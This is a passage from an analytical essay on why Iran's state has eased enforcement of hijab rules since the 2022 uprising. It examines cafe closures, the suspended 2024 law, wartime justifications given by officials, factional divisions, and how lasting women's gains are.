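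- In August Tehran's prosecutor announced an office for "moral security" with 12 judges, whose first tasks were to act against shops selling "unconventional clothing" and to monitor the internet. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* also cites BBC Persian's reports that the morality police were back on the streets.
- In mid-September the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported stricter checks and detentions of women in several cities.
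- On 9 November Iranian media reported that police in Baharestan, a county near Tehran, had inspected 16 businesses, sealed three and served closure notices on seven, according to IranWire's *Police Shut Down Local Cafes in Baharestan* (2026).

Police in Baharestan penalised ten of the 16 places they inspected. No patrol could approach that rate with women in the street, because there are far fewer cafes than women and a cafe cannot walk away. A closed cafe also loses money every day. The police commander cited missing licences and earlier warnings too, so headscarves were not the only issue. The pressure also reaches people who have not been penalised. Pariya Senyari sells crop tops and short skirts in central Tehran, but she told AFP that she keeps long coats in her shop window to avoid trouble. The authorities are trying to make owners do the enforcement, as Hong Kong did with its restaurants,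 but owners who turn away uncovered women lose customers.

On 28 September Iranian media reported that the judiciary chief, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, had told the prosecutor-general to end "nudity" in the streets, but "with prudence and judgment". On 10 November the authorities announced that they had arrested several people in central Tehran for promoting the abandonment of the hijab. That same week, women were walking through the capital in sleeveless shirts, ripped jeans and short skirts.

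### Why the state held back

The number of women who would have to be punished helps explain why enforcement moved to cafes. If 500,000 women in Tehran went uncovered on a single day and each of the 12 judges in the city's new office decided 20 cases a day, that day's violations would keep them busy for more than eight years. The number explains the timing less well, because uncovered women were already common in 2023 and 2024, when the state was adding cameras, patrols and Nazer. The state also had the force to punish many people quickly. It arrested tens of thousands within weeks in early 2026, though it could hardly have kept that up every month to enforce a dress code. It also had a law ready that would have imposed fines and travel bans on a large scale, and chose not to use it.

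The suspension of that law is the best evidence that leaders feared another uprising like the one in 2022. It came six months before the first of the two recent wars, so wartime unity cannot explain it. Under the constitution, the council's decisions take effect only when the supreme leader confirms them, and the elder Khamenei had long called for firm enforcement. He must at least have accepted that enforcing the law would be worse than leaving it unused. Still, fear of an uprising did not always restrain the state, since the patrols returned in 2023, when that fear was presumably strongest. That October, Armita Geravand, 16, died after collapsing on the Tehran metro. Rights groups said a hijab guard had assaulted her, which the authorities denied, and no national uprising followed. Six months later the police launched the Noor Plan.

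Officials now mostly cite the war as the reason for not enforcing the rules more strictly. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, a politician and the new supreme leader's father-in-law, said in September 2026 that the authorities could not act on headscarves "as we ought to because of wartime conditions". Hossein Taeb, the new head of the Basij militia, told commanders to deal with the issue without harming internal cohesion. Abdol Hossein Khosrowpanah, who heads a state council on universities and culture, complained to reporters that whenever hard-liners raise the subject, "they say there's a war, let's not make trouble".

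These statements are unusually good evidence because Haddad Adel and Khosrowpanah both want stricter enforcement and have no reason to exaggerate the obstacles to it. They are weaker evidence of what began the retreat. Enforcement had been easing since before the war, and blaming the war spares officials from admitting that women had refused to obey. The war probably deepened the retreat and made it easier to justify. Ejei still demanded action while the blockade continued, so leaders evidently disagree about how much caution the war requires.

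That disagreement is the remaining explanation. Hard-liners think officials lack the will to enforce the law, and they blame President Masoud Pezeshkian, who promised before his election in 2024 to ease enforcement. The Levant Files' *Special Coverage* (2026) describes attacks on his vice president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, for his assessment of whether the law can be enforced, and finds that conservatives are also divided. In August, Ahmad Alamolhoda, the supreme leader's representative in Mashhad's province, portrayed women without the hijab as a domestic force that the United States could use, and called on officials to put all their resources into stopping them. Radio Farda (2026), RFE/RL's Persian service, reported that month that Mashhad's prosecutor had ordered firm action against people he accused of promoting nudity.

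Divisions among leaders explain the uneven enforcement well, since a prosecutor in one city can close cafes while a clerk in another lets women without headscarves through. They explain the overall retreat less well, because the same factions disagreed about headscarves before 2022 and the patrols operated anyway. Enforcement had since become riskier because women had protested and then gone without headscarves in such numbers that any patrol could set off new unrest. Because the protests produced both the widespread noncompliance and the fear of unrest, nobody can say what either would have achieved alone. Iran is therefore weaker evidence for quiet noncompliance on its own than for quiet noncompliance that follows an uprising.

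### How much the women have won

Of the four strengths of a check, relief for individuals is the clearest here. Millions of daily choices about dress that used to carry a risk of arrest now mostly do not, at least in the big cities. Relief is less certain for anyone who becomes conspicuous, because the state has largely stopped trying to punish everyone but still picks out people whom others might follow. The singer Parastoo Ahmadi was sentenced to 74 lashes in 2026 for performing without a hijab, and another singer, Hiwa Seyfizade, said that a court had given her four years in prison after a public concert in Tehran.

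Enforcement has clearly weakened across the population too. This weakening has lasted about four years, with interruptions, despite the Noor Plan, the state's most technologically ambitious attempt to reverse it.

The government has at best partly withdrawn the programme. It suspended the 2024 law without repealing it. Officials announced the end of the street patrols in 2022 and again in 2025, but the patrols returned after the first announcement and reportedly after the second. The original rule is still in the penal code.

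No lasting limit on enforcement exists. Ejei runs the courts where a woman would have to appeal, and when Dadbaan, an Iranian legal network, objected that vague terms like "moral security" could not justify arrests, it could only publish a statement. Many women still consider the change irreversible, including the filmmaker Mojgan Ilanlou, who told RFE/RL that it "cannot be reversed or controlled." Scott's argument about custom partly supports her, because to restore the rule the government would now have to confront women who have not worn a scarf for years and girls who have never got used to one.

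The January killings are the strongest reason for doubt. Within a few months the same government tolerated bare heads and killed thousands of people who called for its overthrow. The women's rights activist Mansoureh Shojaee told RFE/RL that the government uses the sight of unveiled women as propaganda to show that it will tolerate bare heads from anyone who accepts its rule. Niyusha also suspects that the authorities have allowed a little more freedom to keep people quiet. On this reading, leaders gave way on the headscarf rule because they decided the state could survive without it, and they might enforce the rule again once they felt safe.
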